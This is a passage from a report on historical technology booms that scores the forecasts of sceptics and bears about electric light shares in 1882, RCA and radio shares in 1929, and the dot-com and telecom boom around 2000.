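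In 1882 the British public put £2.2 million in cash into 39 electrical ventures, and 49% of it went to Anglo-American Brush and its sixteen licensees. Edison raised a total of about £370,000 before 1886. As in the railway boom, many of the shares also required holders to pay more money if the company later called for it.

On 20 May 1882 *The Economist* published a warning about electric light shares, which Kennedy and Delargy (2011) quote at length in *Shorting the Future*. The stock market had valued Anglo-American Brush's paid-up capital of £238,000 at £1,721,000 on 16 May, and that value had fallen by £600,000 by the 19th. *The Economist* granted that the electric light was "very probably a great invention" and assumed, for the sake of argument, that it had a vast future. But it argued that competition between rival systems would "effectively prevent the shareholders from becoming millionaires",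 though the people selling them patents and companies might. It added that railways had prospered since the 1840s but their shares had never regained their boom prices. It also compared nine companies' prospectuses and showed that their technical claims contradicted one another.

The article makes one claim about the technology and another about its financing, and gives a reason for each. Its timing was nearly perfect, although anyone who sold borrowed shares that morning faced losses over the next two weeks as Brush shares recovered. They peaked in early June, about 220% above their April price. By the end of December they had fallen 80% from that peak, and in January 1884 they fell to £1.

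At about the same time, another London journalist noticed different dangers. The New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting*, a letter that a Dunedin paper printed on 10 July 1882, reported that Brush shares on which investors had paid £4 were selling at £39. The correspondent was far too optimistic in thinking that electric lighting had proved itself "absolutely" in cost and efficiency. But the letter named patent lawsuits and a better invention as the real risks to investors, and both soon hurt the Brush companies.

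A buyer at £39 would have paid another £4 in calls by early 1884, received about £4 in a special dividend, and lost around £38 of the £43 invested.

### Why the money disappeared

Anglo-American Brush earned most of its money by selling territorial licences, which left the buyers little to spend on lighting. The licensee for London raised £297,000 and spent £235,000 of it on the licence. Instead of investing in better equipment, the parent company paid its shareholders a 12.5% dividend in April 1882 and a 100% dividend in August, together worth about £268,000. Kennedy and Delargy report that its chairman admitted to selling more territories and installing fewer lights than the directors would have liked. In December the company demanded more cash from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans.

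The equipment was also disappointing. Brush's generators powered too few arc lamps to be cheap, and the company had no generator for its incandescent lamps until 1884. It had bought the British rights to those lamps without noticing that their inventor had already sold the rights to someone else.

Shareholders in all the companies of the 1882 boom had together recovered only 43.5% of their cash by 1914. Of 38 companies, 28 went into liquidation, and 18 of those returned nothing. Someone who put £100 into each of the 38, or £3,800 in total, would have ended up with about £738. Investors in Edison's Manchester company also lost most of their money. An investment of £100 there produced £28 in dividends over 32 years and left shares worth £1.90.

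Swan United's shareholders did better, and were about 50% ahead by the end of 1892. The company sold one of the only two good designs of incandescent lamp, invented by the Englishman Joseph Swan. Investors who understood lamps could therefore have profited from the boom, but Kennedy and Delargy think many people could not tell an arc lamp from an incandescent one.

The timing of the crash does not fit financiers' later claim that Parliament caused it. The Electric Lighting Act of August 1882 let local authorities buy a private supplier after 21 years at the value of its equipment, with nothing for future profits. Brush shares were rising sharply in April, when the first draft of the law offered companies only seven years, and they were falling by the time Parliament settled on 21. Licensees abroad, where the law did not apply, failed too. *Shorting the Future* (2020), the later version of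 the same study, reports that fourteen companies that local authorities bought from their shareholders before 1914 earned an average of 12.84% a year. The Act did discourage new power companies, as Kennedy and Delargy accept in their 2025 article, but they do not blame it for the bust.

*The Economist* therefore deserves most of the credit for its reasoning. It correctly predicted that the sellers would keep the money. It also expected competition to eliminate the profits, which was only partly right because many companies failed before they made any. In December 1882 it again predicted that electricity would eventually succeed without rewarding that year's eager investors, but this earns it no further credit because the shares had already crashed.

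H. Osborne O'Hagan, a company promoter, recalled that many professionals had expected Brush shares to collapse and had sold borrowed shares while spreading rumours about the company. He published this recollection in a 1929 memoir, 47 years after the events, so it is not scored here. He reportedly made £100,000 dealing in the shares of a Brush company he had promoted.

### Edison becomes a doubter

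Edison's high-resistance lamp saved copper because it ran at a higher voltage, which delivers the same power with less current. The heat wasted in a wire depends on the square of the current, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts the waste a hundredfold. Edison's stations used direct current at about 110 volts, which limited them to customers within a mile or so. Transformers can change the voltage of alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, so a power station could send it out at thousands of volts and lower the voltage near the customer's house.

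In an 1889 article for the *North American Review*, Thomas Edison said he would like to prohibit alternating current altogether because it was dangerous. He was right that high-voltage wires were killing people in New York, but he treated a problem of insulation and wiring as if it were permanent. A ban would also have protected his patents and existing business. General Electric, which absorbed his company in 1892, sold alternating-current equipment, and by 1896 a station at Niagara Falls was sending alternating current to Buffalo.

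### A pyramid of power companies

Samuel Insull began as Edison's personal secretary, according to the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly. He went to Chicago in 1892 and made electricity cheaper by building large stations and signing up customers who used power at different times of day. He expanded through holding companies, which exist mainly to own shares in other companies. The contents list of *From Insull to Enron* (2005), a legal history, dates this part of his career from 1912.

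By the 1920s the owners of many American power companies had stacked holding companies on top of one another. For example, in a small pyramid, an operating company has power stations worth $100 million, financed with $80 million of 5% bonds and $20 million of shares. A lower holding company buys all the shares with $12 million raised from its own 5% bonds and $8 million from its shareholders. An upper holding company then buys all of the lower company's shares with $4.8 million raised from 5% bonds and $3.2 million from its shareholders. If every company passes all of its profit upwards, the annual returns on the shares are as follows.

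| Profit before interest | Operating company | Lower holding company | Upper holding company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million | 13% | 25% | 55% |
| $6.0 million | 10% | 17.5% | 36% |
| $5.4 million | 7% | 10% | 17.5% |
| $4.8 million | 4% | 2.5% | Cannot pay its interest |

A majority of the top shares costs a little over $1.6 million and controls $100 million of equipment. A 10% rise in the power stations' profits raises the return on the top shares by half, and a 20% fall bankrupts the upper company. Even then, the operating company still supplies electricity and makes money.

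Time magazine reported that investors were speculating in the holding companies, although most of the capital was in the operating companies. The holding companies therefore carried the most risk and attracted the most eager buyers.

William Ripley, a Harvard economist, attacked these arrangements in magazine articles and then in a book, *Main Street and Wall Street* (1927). He objected to promoters who controlled huge businesses with very little money of their own, to shares without votes, and to accounts from which investors could learn almost nothing. His publisher reprinted the book in the month it came out. Ripley accepted that electric power was useful and growing, but wanted its owners to disclose more and its shareholders to have more say.

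He made his diagnosis two and a half years before the market peaked, but he didn't predict when share prices would fall or by how much, so the bust test cannot be applied. He deserves some credit for being right about what was wrong with the companies, though that is different from forecasting a bust.

In 1928 the Senate asked the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices unfair business practices, to investigate the power companies. The inquiry lasted until 1935 and found that holding companies had inflated the value of their assets by trading them with one another. Robert Healy, the lawyer who led it, later described a sale in which one holding company paid another $15.6 million, including a profit of $8.9 million (Healy, 1939). The seller never collected the full amount and ended up in the federal courts, and the buyer went bankrupt. The inquiry began before the boom peaked, but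 most of its findings appeared afterwards, and it made no forecast.

Insull's brother Martin was still debating in February 1931 whether the government should regulate holding companies at all. By then the group was in trouble. Fearing a takeover, Insull had set up two investment companies to hold shares in his power companies, and had borrowed heavily from banks to buy out a rival, using shares as security. Share prices kept falling after the October 1929 crash, and the security was soon worth less than the loans. In April 1932 the two investment companies and Middle West Utilities, his largest holding company, went into receivership, meaning a court put outsiders in charge of them.

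Demand for electricity had barely weakened by comparison. American power companies generated about a seventh less electricity in 1932 than in 1929, and by 1935 they were generating more than ever. Commonwealth Edison, Insull's operating company in Chicago, never went bankrupt. Insull had been right about the technology for forty years, but his pyramid of companies could not survive three bad years.

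Critics became more numerous after the collapse. Bauer's *America's Struggle for Electric Power* (1935) had a chapter called "Holding Companies Run Amuck", but also chapters on falling costs and the industry's expansion. Like Ripley, Bauer criticized the owners, but his book came too late to count as a warning.

### Forty years to change a factory

Electricity also took much longer to pay off than its enthusiasts expected, and the payoff came in a different place. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, seventeen years after Edison's Manhattan station opened, about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machines. Both shares took roughly another twenty years to reach 50%.

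Factories were slow to adopt electricity because a steam engine had to turn every machine through one system of shafts and belts, and owners had built narrow, multi-storey buildings around it. The first electric factories replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. The large savings came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory for these savings.

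Productivity in American manufacturing grew much faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David found that the spread of electric motors accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration. This correlation can exaggerate the motors' effect, since the industries that bought the most of them may have been modernising in other ways. The dates of adoption are much more certain than the share of the acceleration that motors caused.

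This delay changes how we should score doubters. In 1882, a doubter could have predicted correctly that electricity would not transform factories by 1900, or wrongly that it never would, and for two decades the two forecasts would have looked equally good. We should judge a dated forecast in the year it names, and count a claim of impossibility as wrong once somebody does the thing at a profit. By that standard Preece was wrong, even though most homes had no electric light for decades.

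The delay is harder on investors, because companies need cash long before the technology matures. By the end of 1885 nearly all of the Brush licensees had disappeared. For a decade after 1882, annual new investment in the British electrical industry rarely reached 20% of the 1882 level. The rapid growth from the mid-1880s onwards came mostly from industry and transport, whereas the investors of 1882 had bought shares in lighting.

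### The scores

| Who | When | Technology | Money | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preece | 1879 | Wrong, but corrected himself in 1881 | No claim | Not applicable |
| Stone | 1879 | Wrong | No claim | Not applicable |
| Higgs | 1879 | Right | No forecast | Not applicable |
| *The Economist* | May 1882 | Right | Right, mostly for the right reasons | About two weeks before the peak |
| New Zealand Herald correspondent | Mid-1882 | Right on use, too optimistic on cost | Named the right dangers, no forecast | Near the peak |
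| Edison | 1889 | Wrong on alternating current | No claim | Not applicable |
| Ripley | 1926–27 | Accepted it | Right on the companies' structure, no price forecast | More than two years before the peak |
| Insull | 1920s | Right | Wrong | Not applicable |

Only *The Economist* made a financing forecast that passes both the bust test and the warning-day test. No one in the table reached the right view of the shares by wrongly doubting the invention. The engineers who dismissed electric light said nothing about the shares, and the people who criticised the companies expected the lamps to work.

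## Who foresaw the fall of radio shares in 1929?

In the 1920s, the people who doubted radio were different from those who doubted the American stock market. Those who expected broadcasting to fade were wrong and made no forecast about shares, while forecasters who warned of a crash rarely mentioned radio, although it was the most fashionable sector in the market. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio company, lost 98% of their value between September 1929 and May 1932, even as the number of homes with a radio kept rising.

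### How radio reached the living room

Before 1920 radio was used mostly to send Morse code to ships, but a few people had already thought of using it for broadcasting. Lee de Forest, the American inventor of an early vacuum tube, quoted in his 1950 memoirs a 1907 note in which he looked forward to sending opera into every home. Memoirs published so much later are weak evidence, but he did broadcast singers from New York's Metropolitan Opera in 1910. By 1916 he and others were transmitting news and music to several listeners at once, according to Press (2010) in *This Day in Information*.

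De Forest's early investors lost money, and in 1913 federal prosecutors tried him and several colleagues for selling shares fraudulently through the post. Biographers report that the prosecutor ridiculed de Forest's promise that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. The jury acquitted de Forest and convicted two of the others, and in 1915 engineers at the telephone company AT&T sent speech from Virginia to Paris. The prosecutor was right about the shares but wrong about the invention, which was true of none of the critics of electricity. He receives no score because he spoke after investors had lost their money.

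David Sarnoff, a manager at American Marconi, which became RCA in 1919, is famous for a memo proposing a "Radio Music Box" for the home. The memo is traditionally dated to 1915, but Press notes that he may have written it in 1916, in 1920 or even later. In the mid-1920s Sarnoff asked a researcher to find the original, but the researcher found nothing earlier than 1916. Even a 1920 memo would still have been a real forecast, because RCA sold its first Radiola sets in 1922.

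In his 1920 version Sarnoff predicted sales of a million sets in three years, for $75 million. RCA's radio sales in its first three years were $83.5 million, so his figure was only about 10% too low. Florencia Pierri, writing for the College of New Jersey's Sarnoff collection, calls his original estimates of homes and profits wildly low, which is fair for homes but not for the 1920 sales figure.

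The number of American radio stations rose from 5 in 1921 to 556 in 1923, and yearly sales of radio equipment rose from $60 million in 1922 to $843 million in 1929, according to Taylor's *RCA and the Roaring Twenties*. Census Bureau statistics show that 60,000 homes had a radio in 1922, 2.75 million in 1925 and 10.25 million, about a third of all households, in 1929.

Collections of bad predictions credit Thomas Edison with saying in 1922 that the radio craze would die out, usually without giving a source. His doubts about radio are better documented in 1926, when newspapers reported that he considered it a failure for music and expected the phonograph to win back its customers. Edison made phonographs, so he had a financial interest in that outcome. His company stopped making records in October 1929.

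H. G. Wells, the English novelist who often wrote about the future, argued in a 1927 essay that the popularity of broadcasting would not last. He thought people could get better music from a gramophone and better news from a paper, whenever they wanted them, so only lonely people and those who could not read easily would keep listening. He was judging broadcasting by its early programmes, much as Preece had judged electric lighting by the lamps of 1879. Britain had a little over two million licensed radio homes when Wells wrote, and nearly nine million in 1939.

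### The price of an RCA share

RCA split each share into five in 1929, so earlier prices have to be divided by five to compare them with later ones. The shares traded at about $85 at the start of 1928, or about $17 adjusted for the split. The 1929 peak and the 1932 low come from Taylor, and the 1937 price comes from Time. The figures for homes come from the Census Bureau and are for the same years.

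| When | RCA share price | Homes with a radio |
|---|---|---|
| January 1928 | $17 | 8 million |
| September 1929 | $114.75 | 10.25 million |
| May 1932 | $2.50 | 18.5 million |
| Autumn 1937 | About $8 | 24.5 million |

Millions of families bought their first radio during the Depression, but they bought cheaper sets.

At its peak, RCA traded at 72 times its yearly earnings, according to *More Lessons Of History* (Shread, 2001). The economic historian Eugene White reports that large companies had traded at 12 to 15 times earnings before the boom (*Bubbles and Busts*, 2004). At 15 times the same earnings, an RCA share would have been worth about $24, 79% below its peak. So the shares could have fallen that far without any bad news about radio, if investors had gone back to paying pre-boom multiples of earnings.

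RCA paid no dividends, so its shareholders depended entirely on the share price. For them to earn 9% a year over ten years, with the shares then trading at 15 times earnings, RCA's earnings would have had to grow by about 27% a year. White cites a growth rate of 8.9% for large companies in 1925–29, which were very good years.

RCA's shares took until 1966 to regain their pre-crash price. General Electric bought the company in 1986 for $66.50 a share. By then a three-for-one split had turned each 1929 share into three, worth $199.50 in total. That was 74% above the peak almost 57 years earlier, a gain of about 1% a year before dividends.

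Betting against RCA during the boom was also dangerous. Time's *Business & Finance* described how the broker Michael Meehan, acting for a group of rich speculators, bought so many shares that short sellers, who had sold borrowed shares, struggled to buy them back. This tactic, known as a corner, pushed the price up by $30. Kolster Radio, a smaller company that made receivers, rose from $10 to $95 between 1927 and 1929 and filed for bankruptcy in 1930.

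### Babson, Warburg and Noyes

Roger Babson ran a forecasting business in Massachusetts. On his "Babsonchart" he drew a line for the normal growth of American business. He believed, by analogy with Newton's law of action and reaction, that a period above the line must lead to an equally large one below it. He could use this method to predict that a slump was due, but not when it would start.

On 5 September 1929 Roger Babson told his annual business conference that a crash was coming "sooner or later" and that it might be "terrific". Share prices dropped that afternoon in what journalists called the "Babson Break", and the speech made him famous. But he had been giving such warnings since the mid-1920s, according to the magazine Financial History (2026). His opponent Irving Fisher quoted the speech more fully in *The Stock Market Crash* (1930), including Babson's statement that he was repeating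 what he had told the conference in 1927 and 1928.

Paul Warburg was a banker who had helped design the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. In March 1929 he warned in his bank's annual report that if speculation went too far, the collapse would cause "a general depression involving the entire country". The table uses the Dow Jones index of large companies to compare his warning with Babson's. The index peaked at 381 on 3 September 1929, fell to 199 in November and reached its low of 41 in July 1932.

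| Warning | Dow at the time | Further rise to the peak | Change by November 1929 | Change by July 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babson, September 1927 | About 195 | 95% | +2% | −79% |
| Babson, September 1928 | About 240 | 59% | −17% | −83% |
| Warburg, March 1929 | About 310 | 23% | −36% | −87% |
| Babson, 5 September 1929 | 370 | None | −46% | −89% |

All four warnings pass the warning-day test, but Babson's 1927 warning passes only because stocks fell further in the Depression. At its low in the 1929 crash, the Dow was still slightly above its level when he gave that warning. His famous speech came two days after the peak, too late to count under the rules used here, though nobody could have known then that the peak had passed.

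Counting dividends weakens the case for the early warnings further. Based on White's table of yearly share prices and dividends, adjusted for inflation, an investor who paid 128 for a basket of large American shares at the start of 1926 collected 63 in dividends over the next seven years and still had shares worth 100 at the start of 1933, a total gain of 27%. Someone who bought a year later and held until the same date gained 12%. Buyers at the start of 1928 lost 20%, and buyers at the start of 1929 lost 47%. Prices were even lower in mid-1932, so anyone who sold then did worse. People who ignored Babson's first warnings and held on until 1933 therefore made a gain.

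Babson also underestimated the size of the fall. In the September 1929 speech he predicted a drop of 60 to 80 points in the Dow, as Roos recounts in an article for History.com. That was 16 to 22% of the Dow's level that day, but the index fell by almost half in ten weeks. An investor who trusted his forecast and bought when the Dow reached 300 would have lost 86% by 1932. He later forecast a recovery in 1930.

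Warburg did better, warning six months before the peak that the damage would spread to the whole economy. RCA had already reached $549, or about $110 adjusted for the split, and its September peak was less than 5% higher. But Warburg later changed his explanation. When he died in 1932, the news agency JTA reported that he had blamed the crash on tariffs and other attempts to keep prices high during a flood of mass production, rather than on speculation. He was also too hopeful about the slump, predicting a financial recovery in a speech that JTA reported.

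Alexander Dana Noyes, the financial editor of the New York Times, was sceptical throughout the boom. In his 1955 history of the crash, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith praised Noyes's pages as the greatest force for sobriety in the press, but noted that they had several times announced a collapse too early. Noyes gave no figures or dates, so his lead time is impossible to measure fairly.

The crash also changed which forecasters people remember. Sobel points out in *Why Worry?* that nearly every book on 1929 mentions Babson, while the Princeton economists Joseph Lawrence and Edwin Kemmerer, who were optimistic at about the same time, are largely forgotten. In another popular story, Joseph Kennedy sold his shares after a shoeshine boy gave him tips. Zweig repeats it only as hearsay in *Lessons for 2017 from a Man Who 'Called' the Crash of 1929*, and this report does not score it because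 Kennedy published no warning at the time.

### Fisher's argument from invention

On 15 October 1929 Irving Fisher of Yale, one of the best-known economists in America, said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". The Dow fell by more than 40% within a month, and Fisher lost a fortune of about $10 million. He had a serious argument for his remark, though it is now often mocked.

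Fisher argued that American companies had begun to apply science to industry systematically, and that invention had become a profession instead of a matter of luck. *The Stock Market Crash* quotes an official as saying that the country had granted more patents in the previous ten years than in the century from 1789 to 1889. If research made companies' earnings grow faster, Fisher reasoned, their shares were worth more.

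Small changes in expected dividend growth can justify large changes in a share's price. In a standard formula that White uses, a share is worth *P* = (1 + *g*)*D* / (*r* − *g*), where *D* is this year's dividend, *g* its expected growth rate and *r* the return investors require. If investors require 9% and expect dividends to grow by 4% a year, a share that pays $1 is worth $20.80. If they expect 5%, it is worth $26.25, or 26% more.

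The dividend yield on large American shares fell from 5.7% in 1927 to 3.9% in 1929. If investors required a 9% return, the dividend growth formula can explain the whole fall by a rise in their growth forecast from about 3.1% to 4.9%. Fisher could reasonably have believed that research laboratories would raise growth by that much, which is less than two percentage points.

Fisher turned out to be right about the technology. White reports the economist Robert Gordon's estimates of multi-factor productivity growth, which is the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. The rate was 1.42% a year in 1913–28 and 1.90% in 1928–50, the fastest in Gordon's series. Even so, share prices did not return to their 1929 peak until 1953 or 1954. Fisher's argument also fits the whole market better than it fits RCA, whose share price implied much faster growth.

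Some economists still defend Irving Fisher's view of share prices. *The Stock Market Crash of 1929: Irving Fisher Was Right!* (McGrattan and Prescott, 2001) compares the market value of companies with an estimate of all their productive capital, including intangible capital such as research, and concludes that shares were, if anything, undervalued.

### What the patents show

The economic historian Tom Nicholas tested whether investors were really paying for invention. In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (Nicholas, 2008), he measured how the stock market valued companies' patentable inventions between 1910 and 1939, treating them as "knowledge capital" to compare with physical capital such as factories. He also took account of the patents' quality, because a simple count treats a trivial patent like a breakthrough. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technological Innovation,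 Resource Allocation, and Growth*, report that he found higher market values for companies whose patents were cited by many later patents.

Nicholas found that investors valued knowledge capital much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s and responded to the quality of inventions. He concluded that innovation was an important cause of the rise in share prices in the late 1920s. The crash did not significantly reduce the value of knowledge capital relative to physical capital. For most of the 1930s, high-technology companies did not earn significantly better returns than low-technology ones, which they probably would have done if panicking investors had sold their shares too cheaply.

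These results suggest that investors could tell good inventions from bad ones, which supports Fisher on an important point. But they concern relative prices, and Fisher and the bears disagreed about whether prices as a whole were too high. Two companies might be worth $20 and $10 a share because one has better patents. If the market prices them at $60 and $30, investors have judged the patents' relative value correctly, but they still lose two thirds of their money when prices return to normal.

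More recent work casts doubt on whether prices in bubbles reflect what inventions are worth. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, studied over a million patents and found that, in a bubble, a new patent raised its owner's share price by more than later results justified. Competitors' shares barely fell, although the invention reduced their profits, as if investors thought every company could win.

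### Could investors have recognised the boom?

Economists have tried to explain the share prices of 1929 by faster dividend growth and a greater willingness to take risks. White concludes that neither is enough, but he also argues that nobody can prove a bubble by this method, because prices that look too high may reflect something the economists left out. He therefore thinks central banks should not try to deflate booms and should concentrate on limiting the damage when they end.

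The usual warning signs also appeared late. At the start of 1928, dividends on large American shares were 4.8% of their price, slightly more than the average of 4.6% for 1900–09. The figure was not clearly out of line until 1929, when it was 3.9%. Share valuations therefore gave little support to Babson's warnings of 1926 and 1927, but a good deal to Warburg's.

Lenders to share buyers seem to have noticed the danger. Many investors bought shares "on margin", paying part of the price and borrowing the rest, with the shares as security. A lender loses money only if prices fall so quickly that the shares no longer cover the loan, so the extra interest on these loans reflects the fear of a crash. In *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?*, Rappoport and White found that this extra interest moved as it would if lenders believed that a bubble might burst. After the crash, Fisher accepted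 that borrowing had become unsound but still defended the prices.

The later fall in prices may not prove the bears right. Bierman, an economist at Cornell, argues that the crash helped to cause the Depression, which then kept shares low and so convinced many people that they had been too expensive. According to White, most economists think that the Federal Reserve made a mild recession worse by keeping money tight, partly because it was worried about share prices. If so, the fear of a bubble helped to cause the losses that seemed to confirm it. This is a reasonable defence of Fisher's view of the market, but a weaker defence of RCA's share price, because RCA could have lost most of its value without a depression.

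### The scores

| Who | When | Technology | Money | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Forest | By 1910 | Right | No forecast | Not applicable |
| Sarnoff | 1916–20 | Right, but too low on homes | No claim about shares | Not applicable |
| Edison | 1926 | Wrong | No claim | Not applicable |
| Wells | 1927 | Wrong | No claim | Not applicable |
| Babson | Mid-1920s to 1929 | No claim | Right on direction, far too low on size | About three years before the peak, measured from his first warnings |
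| Warburg | March 1929 | No claim | Right, including the depression | Six months before |
| Noyes | Late 1920s | No claim | Right on direction, no figures | Repeatedly early |
| Fisher | October 1929 | Right | Wrong | Six weeks after |

Babson and Warburg pass both the bust test and the warning-day test, but only Warburg does so with a short lead time. Neither singled out radio. The closest thing to a warning about radio shares came from the managers of Canadian Marconi, a radio company whose shares had soared. White reports that they announced during the boom that the price was too high. A. P. Giannini, head of the bank that became Bank of America, said the same of his own company's shares in 1928. Giannini and the Marconi managers had good information and an obvious interest in keeping quiet.

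## How did the internet's doubters and the dot-com bears fare?

The best-known doubters of the internet in the 1990s were mostly wrong, but they said little about share prices. Critics who thought internet shares were overpriced were mostly right, and few of them doubted the internet. Many of their warnings came early, though, and some fund managers lost clients or jobs before prices fell.

The dot-com boom overlapped with a telecom boom. Dot-coms were young companies that sold goods, services or advertising on the web, while telecom companies laid the fibre-optic cables that carried the traffic. The dot-coms got more attention, but the telecoms spent far more. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008) puts real investment at $10–20 billion for American dot-coms and about $150 billion for American telecoms.

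### Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had used networks since the 1970s and once tracked down a hacker, published *Silicon Snake Oil* in 1995 and summarised it in Newsweek that February. He argued that shopping depends on trust and education depends on good teachers, and that a network could supply neither. In remarks collected by Elon University, he warned that an online shop could take a customer's money and change its address the next day.

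Most of his specific forecasts failed. He doubted that corner video stores would disappear or that his telephone would merge with his computer, and he thought video on demand would "remain a dream", according to The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015). Like Preece with the electric lamp, he judged the invention by its early equipment. Amazon opened in July 1995, and credit-card guarantees and customer ratings solved much of the trust problem.

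Stoll was right about some smaller things. He told Maclean's that within ten years somebody would work out how to charge for information online, and the Wall Street Journal started doing so in 1996. He also expected people to fill any extra capacity with more and larger files. But he thought obscurity and the cost of finding information would protect people's privacy, so he underestimated one of the internet's harms as well as its benefits. Houston Press reports that he later called the Newsweek column his "1995 howler".

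Robert Metcalfe invented Ethernet, the standard way of linking computers in an office, and founded the equipment maker 3Com. In December 1995 he predicted in the magazine InfoWorld that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova" and collapse in 1996. He gave eleven reasons, according to Elon University. One was that customers paid a flat fee however much they used the network, so providers could never afford the equipment that growth required.

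Metcalfe predicted a "gigalapse", an internet outage totaling a billion lost user-hours. In the largest outage of 1996, AOL's customers lost 118 million user-hours, about an eighth of that. In April 1997 he put his column predicting the collapse in a blender with some water and ate it in front of about 1,000 people. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) admitted that he had been wrong but still wanted internet providers to cooperate more.

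The network engineer Scott Bradner (1997) answered Metcalfe well in *Was Bob a year too early?*, pointing out that the internet is a collection of separate providers, so one can fail without bringing down the rest. Metcalfe's point about flat fees was better than his forecast. Investors paid for much of the new capacity, and many never got their money back.

In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, Krugman (1998), then an economist at MIT, went through 100 innovations that the futurist Herman Kahn had thought very likely by 2000. Krugman found that only about a third had arrived, mostly in information processing. He concluded that computers were improving quickly but that the industries making them were too small a part of the economy to transform it.

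The article ended with a list of predictions, including the famous one that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would be "no greater than the fax machine's". Snopes confirms that this quotation is real, unlike those credited to Duell and Watson. Krugman's reason was a flaw in Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb named after the same Metcalfe. The law holds that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users, but Krugman objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other".

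Krugman's premise was reasonable. In 2006 Odlyzko and two colleagues proposed that a network's value grows more like *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of users. By that formula, going from one million users to two million slightly more than doubles the value instead of quadrupling it. But a network whose value grows only in proportion to its number of users can still become enormous, so his conclusion did not follow.

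Krugman also predicted that productivity growth would drop sharply in 1998, that inflation would probably exceed 3% in 1999, and that the term "information economy" would sound silly within ten years. All three predictions were wrong. His forecast of a raw-material crunch within twenty years did better, since oil and food prices soared in 2007 and 2008. Econlib (2014) quotes him admitting he was wrong to doubt the productivity boom.

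BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* calls Krugman's forecast that the internet's growth would slow a total failure, but finds more merit in his comparison of its economic effect to the fax machine's. American productivity growth doubled to about 3% a year from 1996 to 2004, then fell back to about 1.5%. Even so, the fax machine never produced a comparable gain, even a temporary one.

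In May 2000 the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned Krugman's prediction on a mailing list (Hanson 2000, *Krugman critiques Dow 36K*). He thought Cisco, which made network equipment, probably had a greater market value than the whole fax industry. Bostrom was right about the internet, but Cisco's market value was poor evidence, since its shares fell by nearly 90% between March 2000 and October 2002 while internet use kept growing.

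### Doubling every 100 days

In the late 1990s, executives, journalists and officials often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, checked this claim in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) and found that traffic was only doubling each year.

Carriers kept their traffic figures secret, so Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate.

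1. About 20 million American homes had internet accounts, and each was online for about 25 hours a month.
2. A home user downloaded about 5,000 bits a second while connected. Together, the homes therefore produced about 1,000 terabytes a month, where a terabyte is a trillion bytes.
3. Offices had more computers than homes did, so total traffic was probably at least 2,000 terabytes a month.
4. Providers published figures for the public exchange points where they passed traffic to one another. These carried about 500 terabytes a month in mid-1996 and 1,200 in December 1997.

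Traffic at the exchange points had grown 2.4-fold in about eighteen months. Had it doubled every 100 days, it would have grown more than fortyfold. Coffman and Odlyzko acknowledged that they did not know what share of all traffic passed through the exchange points, which weakens this evidence.

Odlyzko made a simpler check in a later article, *Internet growth*. The government had measured traffic at about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. He calculated that doubling every three months for six years would have multiplied this by almost 17 million. Each of the world's 500 million users would then have needed about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, but most had modems that could carry at most 28,000.

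The claim had once been roughly true, as traffic grew about a hundredfold in 1995 and 1996 before growth slowed in 1997. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, traced the wording from an April 1998 US Commerce Department paper to a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell, chief scientist of the internet provider UUNet. According to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), the department's only citation for a similar sentence was a telephone interview with someone at a market research firm.

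Odlyzko noted on NANOG, the mailing list of North American network operators, that O'Dell's later statements were mostly about capacity. By late 2000, O'Dell was writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold. At those rates, the share of capacity in use falls by three quarters every year.

Telecom companies had reasons to build as if internet traffic were doubling every three or four months. Some managers believed it was, especially newcomers whose own small businesses had grown that fast. Such growth also promised large profits. In late 2000 the head of the carrier Level 3 told financial analysts that traffic was doubling at that rate and that fibre could not possibly keep up with demand.

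Most experienced engineers knew the claim was wrong but kept quiet. Odlyzko asked them why and summarised the replies in NANOG's *off-topic* thread. Some felt loyal to colleagues in a small profession. Executives at Genuity, an independent provider, feared that an honest figure would make people think the company was losing customers. The claim also helped managers win budget arguments, because nobody examined expansion plans closely when demand seemed to be exploding.

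AT&T's internet division had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, until Odlyzko convinced its managers that it was only about doubling. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling annually. Many people at the meeting with Odlyzko were still disappointed, partly because the apparent fall in market share had been a good argument for more money.

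Building more capacity did not create the missing demand. Traffic from America to the Swiss academic network grew by 88% a year between 1996 and early 2001, while the link's capacity grew by 165% a year. When engineers tripled that capacity in late 1998, traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual rate.

Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* dates the telecom crash to the moment when investors saw that capacity greatly exceeded traffic. Odlyzko estimates that about $100 billion spent on long-distance fibre was wasted. Global Crossing and WorldCom, which owned UUNet, went bankrupt in 2002. The 1998 study made no forecast about shares, but it came out seventeen months before the market's peak, and anyone pricing telecom shares could have used it.

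### Greenspan's question

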